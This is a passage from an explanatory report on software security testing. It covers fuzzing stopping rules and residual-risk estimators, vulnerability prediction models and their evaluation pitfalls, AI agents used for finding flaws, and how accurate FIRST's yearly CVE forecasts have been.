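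Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program. After 99 inputs, four pieces of code have run exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input follows a long new path, which raises the count to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Their remedy, adapted from the statisticians Ma and Chao, is to count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code that has run exactly once. Three of the hundred inputs did, so the estimate becomes 0.03.

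They tested both versions on eight real programs, using a fuzzer that doesn't adapt to what it finds. To measure the true discovery probability at any moment, they kept the fuzzer running until the number of inputs it had tried doubled, and counted how many of the extra inputs reached new code. The new version's error was typically about a fifth of the old one's. The table shows what would happen if a tester stopped as soon as the estimate fell below a chosen threshold. All times are averages over 20 runs.

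| Program | Threshold | Minutes until the true value reached it | Minutes, Good-Turing | Minutes, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite (database) | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 355.9 | 7.2 |
| FreeType (fonts) | 1 in 10,000 | 92.6 | 354.6 | 92.2 |
| libpng (images) | 1 in 1 million | 63.7 | 95.7 | 87.0 |
| libpcap (network traffic) | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 780.7 | 567.2 |

The new version saves hours on SQLite, but neither version is useful for libpcap, where the fuzzer produced hardly any data to estimate from.

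Even a good estimate of the discovery probability greatly overstates the residual risk, because most new behaviour is harmless. In a separate test, Lee and Böhme compared the estimates with how often the fuzzer found bugs in four programs where it eventually found some. Good-Turing was too high by a factor of roughly 120 to 3,600, depending on the program, and the new version by roughly 40 to 350. Anyone who relies on either estimate will test for much longer than necessary, which wastes computing time but doesn't make the program look safer than it is.

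### When the fuzzer learns

Pretending that any input came last works only if the order of the inputs doesn't matter. It doesn't matter for a blackbox fuzzer, which ignores what its inputs do inside the program. But most modern fuzzers are greybox, and their later inputs depend on earlier ones. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it as a "seed" and makes later inputs by changing it slightly.

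Suppose Larkspur accepts an upload only if it begins with a particular four-letter code, and checks the letters one at a time. Random bytes will match all four about once in four billion tries. A greybox fuzzer detects that an input with the right first letter gets slightly further, saves that input, and moves on to the second letter. If each try sets one of the four bytes, chosen at random, to a random value, the fuzzer needs about a thousand tries per letter, so once it has three letters right, each try has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the check. Any flaw behind the check is now much easier to reach, but most of the inputs in the record date from when the fuzzer had almost no chance of reaching it.

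Böhme pointed out this effect, called adaptive bias, in 2018, when he tested the estimates on six programs in a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing with the greybox fuzzer AFL. He found that the errors were reasonably small and shrank as the runs grew longer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimates designed for blackbox fuzzing put the risk of a greybox run substantially too low. An engineer who stopped when such an estimate fell to her limit might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far.

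Two kinds of correction have been proposed to account for how the fuzzing process changes when the fuzzer saves a new seed. The Reset estimator restarts its count at each new seed, since the process stays fixed until the fuzzer saves another. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate count for each seed, makes a Good-Turing estimate from each count, and averages the estimates, giving more weight to seeds the fuzzer is more likely to choose next.

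Lee and Böhme later measured both in 24-hour greybox runs on their eight programs. The errors were so large that Lee and Böhme reported them in powers of ten, which the table converts to factors.

| Estimator | Average error | Range across programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | About 2,600 times too low | 100 to 195,000 times too low |
| Mean Local | About 70 times too high | 13 to 740 times too high |
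| Mean Local, counting inputs instead of pieces of code | About 33 times too high | 2 to 680 times too high |

If Reset gave Larkspur a discovery probability of one in a million and underestimated by its average factor, the true value would be about 1 in 380. The error may be partly due to Reset's formula, which, as Lee and Böhme write it, counts behaviours seen once since the latest seed but divides by all the inputs since the start of the run. Mean Local overestimates, partly because it gives a high default value to any seed the fuzzer hasn't used yet, and some programs produce new seeds all the time. Mean Local is clearly the better choice for a vendor deciding when to stop, although its estimate may not fall to a strict threshold in the time available.

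### How much code can a fuzzer reach?

A vendor might prefer to stop when the fuzzer has covered nearly all the code it can reach. That total, called reachable coverage, is less than the whole program because some code can't run under any input and some can't be reached with the fuzzer's setup. No general procedure can calculate reachable coverage exactly, so researchers have tried to estimate it with formulas like Chao's.

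Waiting for coverage to level off doesn't work. Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, totalling more than a century of computing time. Coverage clearly levelled off in only one program. In most of the others, it rose by a similar amount each time the running time grew tenfold.

They then tested seven estimators. On five tiny programs, they could find the true total by fuzzing until nothing changed, and most of the estimates eventually came within 15% of it. On six real programs, the estimators repeatedly predicted what the researchers call false peaks, after the mountaineering term for a summit that hides a higher one behind it. The table shows Chao's estimate after one day of fuzzing and the coverage after a week, both counted in basic blocks, which are stretches of code that run from start to finish without branching.

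| Program | Covered after a day | Estimated maximum after a day | Covered after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |
| FreeType | 6,294 | 6,836 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| JasPer | 3,959 | 4,517 | 4,584 |
| JsonCpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 3,105 | 3,056 |

In five of the six, the fuzzer passed the estimated maximum within the week. For gif2png, all seven estimators indicated after a day that nothing was left to find, but the fuzzer later covered 20 more blocks. Chao's formula gives only a minimum, so an estimate below the true value is unsurprising, but it is a poor basis for deciding to stop testing.

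The estimates can be inaccurate even without adaptive bias. Liyanage and colleagues also drew blocks at random, with the frequencies recorded in the real runs, to simulate a fuzzer that doesn't learn. This time they knew the total in advance. The estimates still contained almost no information about the total until the simulated run reached about a tenth of the length needed to find every block. After that they came within 3%. A tester therefore can't use these estimates early on to judge how much longer testing would take to reach the total.

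Six programs with unknown totals and five tiny ones provide little evidence about large software. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues propose a much larger test in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (July 2025), a registered report, which means that they published the design before collecting any results. They plan to generate 100 parsers, programs that read structured text, with about 100,000 lines of code each. Because they will build each parser from a formal grammar, they will know which parts of it an input can reach. They will run the greybox fuzzer AFL++ on every parser 100 times for at least 24 hours, a total of over 27 years of computing, and test 12 estimators. They hypothesize that the true total will consistently lie within each estimator's 90% confidence interval.

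The second part of the plan uses 32 real programs with unknown totals. Estimators often use data grouped into blocks of time, such as a record of which code ran in each 15 minutes. Changing the blocks to 5 or 60 minutes shouldn't change the estimated total. If it does, the estimator is unreliable. Passing this check wouldn't show that an estimator is accurate, because it can give the same wrong total at every block length.

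*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a further plan that also has no results so far. It concerns a proposal to stop fuzzing once the number of pieces of code seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. The claim is that by then the fuzzer has little left to learn from coverage, and the number of pieces still unseen is no larger than the number seen once. The proof covers only the case in which all pieces are equally likely. In real programs some code is far rarer than the rest, and enough very rare pieces would break the rule, as with Larkspur's ten million possible behaviours. The researchers plan to compare greybox and blackbox runs at the proposed stopping point, and to check the estimates on ten generated parsers.

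### Predicting the largest leak

Some vulnerabilities never cause a crash. A password check that compares letters one by one and stops at the first mistake takes slightly longer when a guess starts correctly. An attacker who measures this time can work out the password letter by letter. This unintended source of information is called a side channel.

A differential fuzzer looks for side channels by running a program twice with the same public input but different secrets. It compares how many instructions each run executes and searches for the largest difference. An attacker may be unable to measure a small difference, so the tester wants to know how large a difference the fuzzer would find if it kept running. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) estimate this with the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record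 floods.

Extreme value theory ignores typical values and models only those above a high threshold. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than *t* is approximately

(1 + ξ*t*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, the differences have an upper limit. If it is zero, the probability of large differences falls exponentially with their size. If it is positive, very large differences remain likely enough that the method can't give a useful limit. Baez and colleagues run the fuzzer until a test on the largest differences suggests that extreme values are rare enough for the method to work. They then choose a threshold, fit the curve, and use it to estimate the largest difference to expect in a given number of further tries.

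For a password check from the Apache WSS4J library, for example, the largest difference in the first 3,226 tries was 69 instructions. The curve predicted a maximum of 73 for the next 20,000 tries, with a 95% interval from 48 to 99. The fuzzer found 96, which was well above the central prediction and near the top of the interval.

On 14 small benchmarks, the method beat its strongest competitor, a Bayesian test, in 14.3% of cases and tied in 64.2%. The Bayesian test in effect predicts that the largest difference so far will remain the largest. On all nine benchmarks from larger Java software, the method's average prediction was too high, by 32.8% to 206.8%. Baez and colleagues regard overestimating as a safe kind of error, but on six of the 14 small benchmarks the average prediction was too low, by up to 19%.

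Stopping early could save a billion or more instructions on one of the larger benchmarks. The theory assumes independent draws from a fixed process, but the fuzzer in these tests adapts to what it finds. Baez and colleagues assume that its behaviour stabilises after a warm-up, and they resample the data in blocks to account for dependence between neighbouring tries. They also say that the method predicts the worst difference the current run is likely to find, which may be smaller than the worst the program can produce.

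### What a stopping rule can promise

Some stopping rules are meant only to save money. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. This is a sensible way to share machines among projects, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the remaining risk.

A stopping rule based on discovery probability can give a stronger guarantee. Suppose Larkspur's vendor uses a blackbox fuzzer, has seen no errors, and stops when the estimated discovery probability falls to 1 in 100 million, Böhme's example threshold. If the estimate isn't too low, another million inputs from the same fuzzer would have had at most a 1% chance (a million times 1 in 100 million) of exposing an error that the vendor's tools can detect. But a determined attacker might well try ten billion inputs, and for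 that many the same multiplication gives 100, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

With a greybox fuzzer, multiplying the chance per input by the number of inputs isn't safe even for a million inputs, because that chance can rise as the fuzzer learns. The vendor could use Mean Local and report the risk for the next input only, or save the seeds and measure the risk while the fuzzer runs without learning from new finds. The second estimate is valid for the frozen fuzzer, but one that kept learning might do better.

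*Assurances in Software Testing* proposes that certification companies set thresholds for different levels of allowed risk, and that each certificate state the conditions under which its guarantee holds. A certificate for Larkspur would have to include the version, the fuzzer, the parts of the server the fuzzer exercised and the errors it could detect. If the vendor had fuzzed only the contents of uploaded documents, always under the same short filename, the estimated risk could have fallen below any threshold while the filename bug of 2021 remained in every release.

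## Can code measurements show where vulnerabilities are hidden?

Larkspur's vendor can't test every part of the server equally thoroughly, so it has to choose where to look first. A vulnerability prediction model is meant to help with that choice. It learns how code with known vulnerabilities differs from other code, then ranks files or functions by how likely they are to contain a vulnerability. An average number of flaws per thousand lines can't provide this ranking because it describes the product as a whole.

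### From measurements to a ranking

Whoever builds a model first chooses what to rank, which may be files, single functions, or commits (the changes that programmers submit). The next step is to measure each one. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, an early study of Firefox and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, Shin, Meneely and colleagues used 28 measures of three kinds:

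- **Complexity**, such as the number of lines and how deeply the code nests one condition inside another. Complex code is hard to understand and test.
- **Change history**, such as how often programmers changed a file and how many lines they changed. Each change can introduce a mistake.
- **Developer activity**, such as how many people worked on a file and whether they usually work together. People who rarely work together may not share the same security habits.

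In both projects, 24 of the 28 measures differed significantly between vulnerable files and the rest.

The builder then labels a file "vulnerable" if programmers later changed it to fix a vulnerability. The builder labels the other files "neutral" rather than "safe" because they may contain undiscovered vulnerabilities.

Training finds the combination of measures that best matches the labels. A common method is logistic regression, which adds up the measures with a weight for each and converts the sum *z* into a probability:

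*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose training on Larkspur's history gives *z* = −4 + 0.1 × (changes in the past year) + 0.002 × (lines of code). A document converter file with 20 changes and 1,000 lines has *z* = 0, so its probability is 50%. The file that reads the names of uploads has 100 lines and no changes in the past year, so its *z* is −3.8 and its probability is about 2%. This puts it near the bottom of the ranking, even though it contains the filename bug.

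### An inspection queue of 1,000 files

In *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?*, Shin and Williams tested these models on Firefox 2.0. Of its 11,051 files, 363 (about 3%) had known vulnerabilities. Those files averaged 867 lines and 25 changes in the year before release, while files with no known bugs or vulnerabilities averaged 136 lines and one change.

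Two measures describe how well a model does. Recall is the share of vulnerable files that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are vulnerable. The Firefox models reached a recall of about 90% with a precision of 9%. In a program of 1,000 files, those rates would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| No known vulnerability | 273 | 697 | 970 |
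| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Recall is 27/30, or 90%, and precision is 27/300, or 9%. If an engineer spends two hours on each flagged file, reviewing all 300 takes 600 hours, or about 22 hours for each vulnerable file. She may also miss the flaw in a vulnerable file she reads.

The model is still useful, because someone picking files at random would have to read about 900 to cover 27 of the 30. But the flagged files tend to be long. One of the Firefox models flagged only a third of the files, but these contained 67% of the code, so it would save only about a third of the reading.

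Precision is low mainly because vulnerable files are rare. The model in the table wrongly flags 28% of the neutral files. If 200 of the 1,000 files were vulnerable and the model made errors at the same rates, it would flag 180 of them along with about 225 neutral files, for a precision of 44%. Shin and Williams saw this effect with ordinary bugs. These affected 20% of Firefox's files, and a model predicted the buggy files with 47% precision. When Shin and Williams relabelled most of the buggy files as neutral, so that buggy files became as rare as vulnerable ones, precision fell sharply.

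A model trained on ordinary bugs found vulnerable files about as well as one trained on vulnerabilities, once the cut-off was adjusted. This suggests that the measurements mostly identify code that is prone to problems in general.

Accuracy, the share of all files that a model classifies correctly, is misleading here. It is 72% for the model in the table but 97% for a model that flags nothing. Shin, Meneely and colleagues warned about this because under 1.4% of the files in their study were vulnerable. Their models found over 80% of those files and wrongly flagged less than 25% of the others, but these rates correspond to a precision of only about 4%.

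### Using only what people knew at the time

Many studies test a model by cross-validation. They split the files into groups at random, train the model on all but one group, and test it on the one left out. A model can then be trained on flaws found in 2010 and tested on flaws found in 2008.

In *Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Jimenez, Papadakis and Le Traon collected 743 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. For each of 20 release dates, they trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data. About 3% of the test files were vulnerable, as in the kernel itself.

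| What the model learned from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Which files the code includes or which functions it calls | 73% | 46% |
| Complexity, change history and number of developers | 39% | 24% |
| Words in the source code | 93% | 27% |

These results are much more precise than the Firefox ones, though the models missed more than half of the vulnerable files. The test may still have been too easy, because Jimenez and colleagues compared the vulnerable files with files that nobody had ever reported as vulnerable. A forecaster in 2010 wouldn't have known to leave out files whose flaws were first found in 2014.

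In 2023, for example, Larkspur's filename bug had been in the code for two years and nobody had found it. Anyone training a model that year would have labeled the file as clean, and the model might have learned to classify similar code as safe.

A follow-up by Jimenez and others in 2019 trained models only on the labels available at the time. *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*, by Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues, reports the follow-up's results as Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. The averages were 0.08 for Linux, 0.22 for OpenSSL and 0.10 for the network analyser Wireshark. For comparison, the queue of 1,000 files scores 0.23, and the earlier kernel models scored roughly 0.25 to 0.6.

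Sellitto and colleagues then tested one model, based on 12 code measurements, on many releases of two web applications, phpMyAdmin and Moodle. They made the test more realistic in two steps:

1. With cross-validation, precision was 98% for phpMyAdmin and 99% for Moodle, with recall of 78% and 62%. Much of this success may come from repetition, because a file can stay nearly the same for many releases, so the model may train on one copy and test on another.
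2. When they trained on three releases and tested on the next, but kept the labels from later discoveries, the results stayed good. They became much worse when the researchers discarded neutral files to balance the classes, which left little to train on.
3. When they also removed the labels that nobody could have known yet, the results became erratic and generally poor. Some predictions were worse than guessing.

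The last step may be too harsh, because it used the labels available at the time for testing as well as training. If the model had flagged Larkspur's upload file in 2023, the test would have counted that as a false alarm.

Undiscovered vulnerabilities affect every precision figure for these models. Shin and Williams pointed out that many of their models' false alarms could turn out to be correct as people find more flaws. Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025) saw this happen in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* when they added code to their tests that was considered clean at the time but later found to be vulnerable. The models flagged most of this code, which lowered their measured precision because the tests counted those flags as false alarms.

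Models trained in 2025 may have treated a lot of flawed code as clean. In software where the age of flaws is known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025, according to *SoK*, a review of what AI can do in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). A model trained in 2025 would have treated the code containing those flaws as clean, unless that code had other known flaws.

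### A few bad changes among a million

Newer models often rank commits so that a reviewer can check a risky change before it becomes part of the product. There are far more commits than there used to be. GitHub handled a billion in all of 2025, but by early April 2026 it was handling 275 million a week, according to *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

Earlier tests of these models used only commits that introduced a vulnerability and commits that fixed one, in roughly equal numbers. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) added the ordinary commits that make up most of a project's history. It tested eight models on over a million commits from the Linux kernel and the video program FFmpeg. The score is roughly the average precision as the reviewer works down the ranking until she has found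 every bad commit. With ordinary commits included, the average score for Linux fell from 0.805 to 0.016.

That 98% drop exaggerates how much worse the rankings became. A random order scores about the same as the share of bad commits, which was about 0.53 in the old test and under 0.01 in the new one. On average, the models still scored at least twice as high as a random order. But a score of 0.016 is too low to help a reviewer with limited time, and JIT-Fine, the best model in the old test, scored 0.005 on Linux, about the same as a random order. Five standard methods for handling rare targets didn't help.

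The labels are uncertain too. To find the commit that introduced a flaw, researchers look for the fix, then trace the repaired lines back through the project's history. Tran and colleagues compared three automated ways to find fixes in OpenSSL. One searched commit messages for security-related words and found 1,086 fixes. The other two had only 16 fixes in common, and each found more than 100 that the other missed. Tracing can also go wrong. For one OpenSSL flaw, two versions of the same tracing method identified different commits as the source.

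Tran and colleagues trained six models on 28 differently labelled datasets and measured how many bad commits each model could find within a fixed amount of inspection effort. The rankings were most reliable when people identified the fixes and the researchers combined them with a tracing method designed for vulnerabilities. A careful automated search for fixes did about as well, so a vendor may not need to label its whole history by hand.

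### Do language models predict or remember?

Language models take the code itself as input instead of a list of measurements. Paramitha and colleagues tested five neural networks, including CodeBERT, a small language model trained on source code. For each year, they trained the models on the flaws known by then and tested them on the next year's. If the models were learning something general, they should have improved steadily with more data, but only one of 40 tests for a trend showed improvement. Several models had high average precision and recall on the Linux data, so some were good from the start but didn't get better.

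The researchers left out large language models because their training data already includes past flaws, and nobody can remove that knowledge from them. A test on flaws from 2023 may then measure memorization instead of prediction. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a set of test problems in Java, addresses this by requiring two scores, one for all flaws and one for those published after the model's training data ends. Many researchers still don't separate flaws by date. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of studies in this area, found that random splits between training and test data are still common.

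*From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) tested four open-weight language models and two smaller neural networks trained to detect vulnerabilities. The test used 200 Linux and Chromium flaws disclosed from May 2025 onwards, after the language models were released. Only about 2% of the 13,326 functions in the test were vulnerable. Most of the models failed to detect the flaws reliably, or to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. A model that can't make that distinction may be recognising risky-looking code, much as the Firefox models did.

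Memorization may not be the main problem. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested eight language models and 15 specially trained versions on 834 Linux kernel samples from before and after the start of 2025. The models made similar systematic errors on old and new code. It also found that 84% of the samples the models might have seen before gave them no usable information to memorize.

Results also depend on the kind of flaw. *VULPO* (2025) tested language models on 31 flaws patched after the models' training data ended. The models did fairly well at spotting missing length checks, the mistake in Larkspur's filename code. They did poorly on faulty access control, perhaps because detecting it requires information about who is supposed to have access.

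### Where should an AI agent look first?

In many of these tests, a model classifies a piece of code without running the program. An AI agent can search a whole program, identify a possible flaw and try to trigger it. Lbath and colleagues found that by November 2026 agents had done this on real software without human help, and that about nine in ten of the best systems' reports were correct. Some of these agents use models that anyone can download.

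The nine in ten can't be compared directly with the 9% for Firefox, because an agent reports a specific flaw, often with proof, while a prediction model only flags a file to review. Nobody knows how many flaws the agents miss in real software, but even the best run in *PROBE* missed most of the bugs that maintainers later fixed.

An agent can miss a flaw and find it on a later attempt, so a ranking could help decide how many attempts each file gets. Suppose each of the 30 vulnerable files in the queue has one flaw, and an agent has a 10% chance of finding it each time it searches the file. The vendor can search all 1,000 files equally or only the 300 flagged ones.

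| Searches the vendor can afford | Flaws found, all files | Flaws found, flagged files only |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8 | 18 |
| 30,000 | 29 | 27 |

With 3,000 searches, the first plan gives each file three attempts and the second gives each flagged file ten, so using the ranking more than doubles the number of flaws found. With 30,000, the agent finds nearly every flaw in the files it searches, and the flagged-only plan does worse because it never searches the three vulnerable files that weren't flagged.

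The benefit is smaller if long files take more of the budget to search. If the flagged files contain two thirds of the code, as in Firefox, the smaller budget covers only four or five searches of each, and the agent finds about 10 flaws instead of 18. Repeated runs of one model also tend to find the same bugs, so extra attempts add less than assumed in the table. No published trial seems to have compared agents with and without such a ranking.

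Lbath and colleagues advise software makers with early access to restricted models to search their most exposed code first, though they call this their own deduction. Ranking by exposure depends on how easily an attacker can reach the code rather than how likely the code is to be flawed. It would put Larkspur's upload file near the top, because anyone who can send a file can reach that code. It may also make better use of the people who write the fixes. Maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that outside searchers sent them in bulk, so a vendor with a long list of findings still has to decide which to repair first.

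A ranking can also distort the next model's training data. If the vendor searches only flagged files this year, nearly all the new labels will come from those files, and next year's model will rank similar files even higher. The vendor could reduce this distortion by spending part of its budget on files chosen at random. In the example, a random sample of 100 unflagged files would contain a vulnerable one less than half the time, so the vendor would need a large sample to estimate how many vulnerable files the ranking misses.

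## How accurate are forecasts of yearly vulnerability reports?

A hospital that runs Larkspur also runs hundreds of other products, and it can't inspect the code of most of them. It can still plan for the repair work if it knows roughly how many flaws people will report next year. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, forecasts that number annually in CVE entries, so anyone can check the forecast once the year is over. Its forecast for 2025 was fairly accurate, but by mid-November 2026 the number of CVE entries for the year was already double the 2025 total.

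### How FIRST makes its forecast

FIRST's approach originated in a 2020 paper by Leverett and colleagues. Leverett now runs FIRST's forecasting team. The paper's models forecast the number of entries in the National Vulnerability Database, and their year-ahead forecasts were within 3% of the true value on average.

The standard tool for this is a seasonal time-series model. A simple version starts from the same month last year and adjusts for how this year is going:

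forecast for March = last March + φ × (this February − last February)

If last March had 4,000 CVEs, this February had 300 more than last February, and φ is 0.8, the forecast for this March is 4,240. The model then uses that forecast in place of the real March count to forecast April, and so on through December, so an early error affects all the later months. The full family of models, known as ARIMA, also uses recent forecast errors to make new forecasts. A version called SARIMAX adds seasonal patterns and outside information.

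Leverett and colleagues found that the queue of unpublished CVEs was a useful outside source of information for forecasting. Organisations assign identifiers in order, so when CVE-2020-0100 appears, some of the 99 lower numbers may still be waiting for publication. The researchers later used the actual assignment dates. Three quarters of CVEs were published within about 160 days of assignment, so the queue is much more useful for forecasting the next few months than the end of next year.

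Yearly totals are easier to forecast than monthly ones because entries are published unevenly. In autumn 2020, for example, 243 entries appeared on one day and none on some others. A batch delayed from March to April throws off both monthly forecasts but doesn't change the yearly total.

The greater danger is a structural break, a lasting change in the process that produces the numbers. Leverett and colleagues saw large jumps in the yearly totals around 2005 and 2017, and a smaller one in 2014. A model fitted only to the years before a break will forecast the old level, while one fitted across the break may fit a single jump as steady growth. FIRST's 2026 model allows for the 2017–2018 break, but it had no data on the break that came soon after the forecast.

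### An interval with a long upper side

In February, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. It called this a confidence interval, but planners need a prediction interval. As Leverett and colleagues explained in 2020, a confidence interval covers uncertainty about the average, while a prediction interval also covers how far a single year may fall from it.

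The interval extends 29,415 below the median and 58,246 above it. Leverett told Computer Weekly that the new method allows for this asymmetry because the total was more likely to rise than to fall. The upper end is 1.98 times the median, which is itself 1.98 times the lower end. A forecaster gets these equal ratios by modelling the logarithm of the count and then converting back.

If the logarithm of the yearly count follows a bell curve, the 90% interval for 2026 implies about a 66% chance of more than 50,000 CVEs and about a 10% chance of more than 101,000. FIRST was more confident, announcing that 2026 would be the first year above 50,000. In Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), Leverett put the chance of exceeding 118,000 at 10%, but a central 90% interval leaves only a 5% chance above its upper end. FIRST also said growth would continue in later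 years, although its medians for 2027 (51,018) and 2028 (53,289) are both below its 2026 median.

The interval is this wide mainly because some changes, such as a new search tool or a new numbering policy, can affect thousands of entries at once. If each CVE appeared independently of the others at a steady average rate, the total for a year with an expected 48,000 would usually fall within about 360 of that number.

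### How to score a forecast

The simplest score is the percentage error, the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, averages these gaps over several forecasts and ignores their direction:

MAPE = average of |outcome − forecast| / outcome

If a model forecasts 100 CVEs for each of two months and the outcomes are 125 and 80, the errors are 20% and 25%, so the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 22.5%. The root mean squared percentage error gives large errors more weight by squaring the errors before averaging them, then taking the square root. Neither measure works for a product that has no CVEs in some months, because both divide by the actual number of CVEs. MAPE also treats low and high forecasts unequally, since a forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be off by any amount.

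The main test of a forecaster's intervals is how often they contain the outcome, and one year is too few to measure that. If a forecaster's "90%" intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time, the first one will still probably contain it. Such a forecaster would have less than a 5% chance of nine successes in a row, but even a forecaster whose intervals do contain the outcome 90% of the time has only a 39% chance of that. One failure is also weak evidence, since accurate 90% intervals should miss in one year out of ten.

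The width of the range matters too, because a wide enough range would contain the actual count every year but be useless for planning. FIRST's range for 2025 was 9,000 reports wide, about a fifth of its central estimate. Its 2026 interval was 87,661 wide, almost one and a half times its median. FIRST changed its method between the two forecasts, so a success in 2025 is little evidence about the reliability of the 2026 interval.

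### The outcome for 2025

FIRST (2025) forecast 45,505 CVEs for that year, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. In its announcement, FIRST described this as a rise of 11% on 2024 and 470% on 2023. The 470% figure must be a mistake, because it would put the 2023 total at about 8,000, well below the 14,714 entries that Geer cited for 2017.

Sources disagree about the 2025 CVE count. Jericho's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026) gives 48,175, and Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) cites Gamblin's count of 48,185. Quinn's *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (2026) reports more than 49,100, while Leverett gave Computer Weekly a final total of 49,972.

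| Total for 2025 | Source | Error of the 45,505 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 48,150 | CVE.ICU, cited by Cornelißen | 5.5% |
| 48,175 | Jericho | 5.5% |
| 48,185 | Gamblin, cited by Trend Micro | 5.6% |
| About 49,180 | Implied by FIRST's reported error | 7.48% |
| 49,972 | Leverett, in Computer Weekly | 8.9% |

The first three totals are within 35 of one another, so about 48,200 is the best figure. The higher totals may include rejected identifiers, which Jericho says are technically published and some analysts count. FIRST's reported error fits an outcome near Quinn's figure, so it apparently didn't use 49,972 when it scored its own forecast.

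The forecast range contains all of these totals. Computer Weekly describes Leverett's total as both over the upper mark and 28 short of 50,000, which makes sense only if FIRST had rounded the mark up to 50,000. Leverett would have liked the count to reach the median on New Year's Eve and the upper mark some time in 2026, so FIRST reviewed its method even though the forecast had been good. A forecast that repeated 2024's total of roughly 40,000 would have been 17% too low.

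An accurate forecast of CVEs may not accurately predict the number of vulnerabilities. Jericho notes that VulnDB, a commercial database that covers every CVE as well as many flaws without one, recorded only 44,146 vulnerabilities for 2025. He concludes that at least 4,000 of the year's CVEs don't represent distinct vulnerabilities. Some researchers "farm" identifiers, for instance by requesting a new one for each slightly altered copy of the same hobby program. But part of the gap could come from older flaws that received a CVE only in 2025, since the CVE catalogue doesn't track when people first disclosed a flaw.

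### The forecasts for 2026

In 2025, Leverett expected at least about 51,300 CVEs in 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Later forecasts were higher, but the actual count exceeded them too.

| Forecast | Total for 2026 | When the count passed it |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST, February 2026 | 59,427 (30,012 to 117,673) | Around early September |
| FIRST, June 2026 | About 66,000 | September |
| Experts cited by CISA, September 2026 | 96,000 | By 14 November |

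DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) gives the date of the June forecast. Greig reports the projection of 96,000 CVEs from a CISA document, which gave a count of more than 67,000 by late September. CVE.ICU's mid-November count of 97,664 already exceeded that projection, with more than six weeks of the year left. On 25 November, Jørgenrud's *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (2026) still gave a round figure of 100,000.

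Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months. Together with Gamblin's count for January to April and CVE.ICU's for November, this gives approximate daily rates for three periods, which show how quickly the situation changed.

| Period in 2026 | CVEs a day | June forecast, CVEs a day |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | 169 | Used these months as data |
| May to August | 306 | 180 |
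| 1 September to 13 November | 538 | 188 |

If the autumn rate continued, the year would end with about 123,000 reports, above the upper end of FIRST's interval. A quiet holiday season could slow reporting, but the total would stay below that limit only if the rate fell sharply, to less than 417 reports a day for the rest of the year.

The total may end above 117,673, an outcome to which FIRST's interval gave about a one-in-twenty chance. FIRST's median forecast for 2026 was almost the same as the roughly 58,000 CVEs expected if 2025's growth of about 20% were repeated. The interval was more useful, and so was FIRST's warning in February that 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs were "entirely possible". A hospital that had planned only for the median would have been short of staff by autumn if its patching work grew as fast as the number of CVEs.

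### Was the February forecast 46% too low by April?

In May, Gamblin reported that CVE publications from January to April were 46.3% above FIRST's February forecast. SecurityBrief describes the same comparison in its account of FIRST's June update. Judged by its published median alone, the forecast already looked far too low.

Gamblin measured the overshoot against monthly forecasts that add up to 43,757 CVEs for the year, which is less than the total for 2025. The forecasts for January to April totaled 13,873 CVEs, but 20,293 appeared.

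The CVE count at the end of April was close to the pace implied by the published median forecast of 59,427 for the year. It was 4% above the roughly 19,540 expected if CVEs were spread evenly across the year, and 8% above the number expected if January to April had the same share of the year's CVEs as in the monthly forecasts. The forecast failed later, when the rate of new CVEs kept rising.

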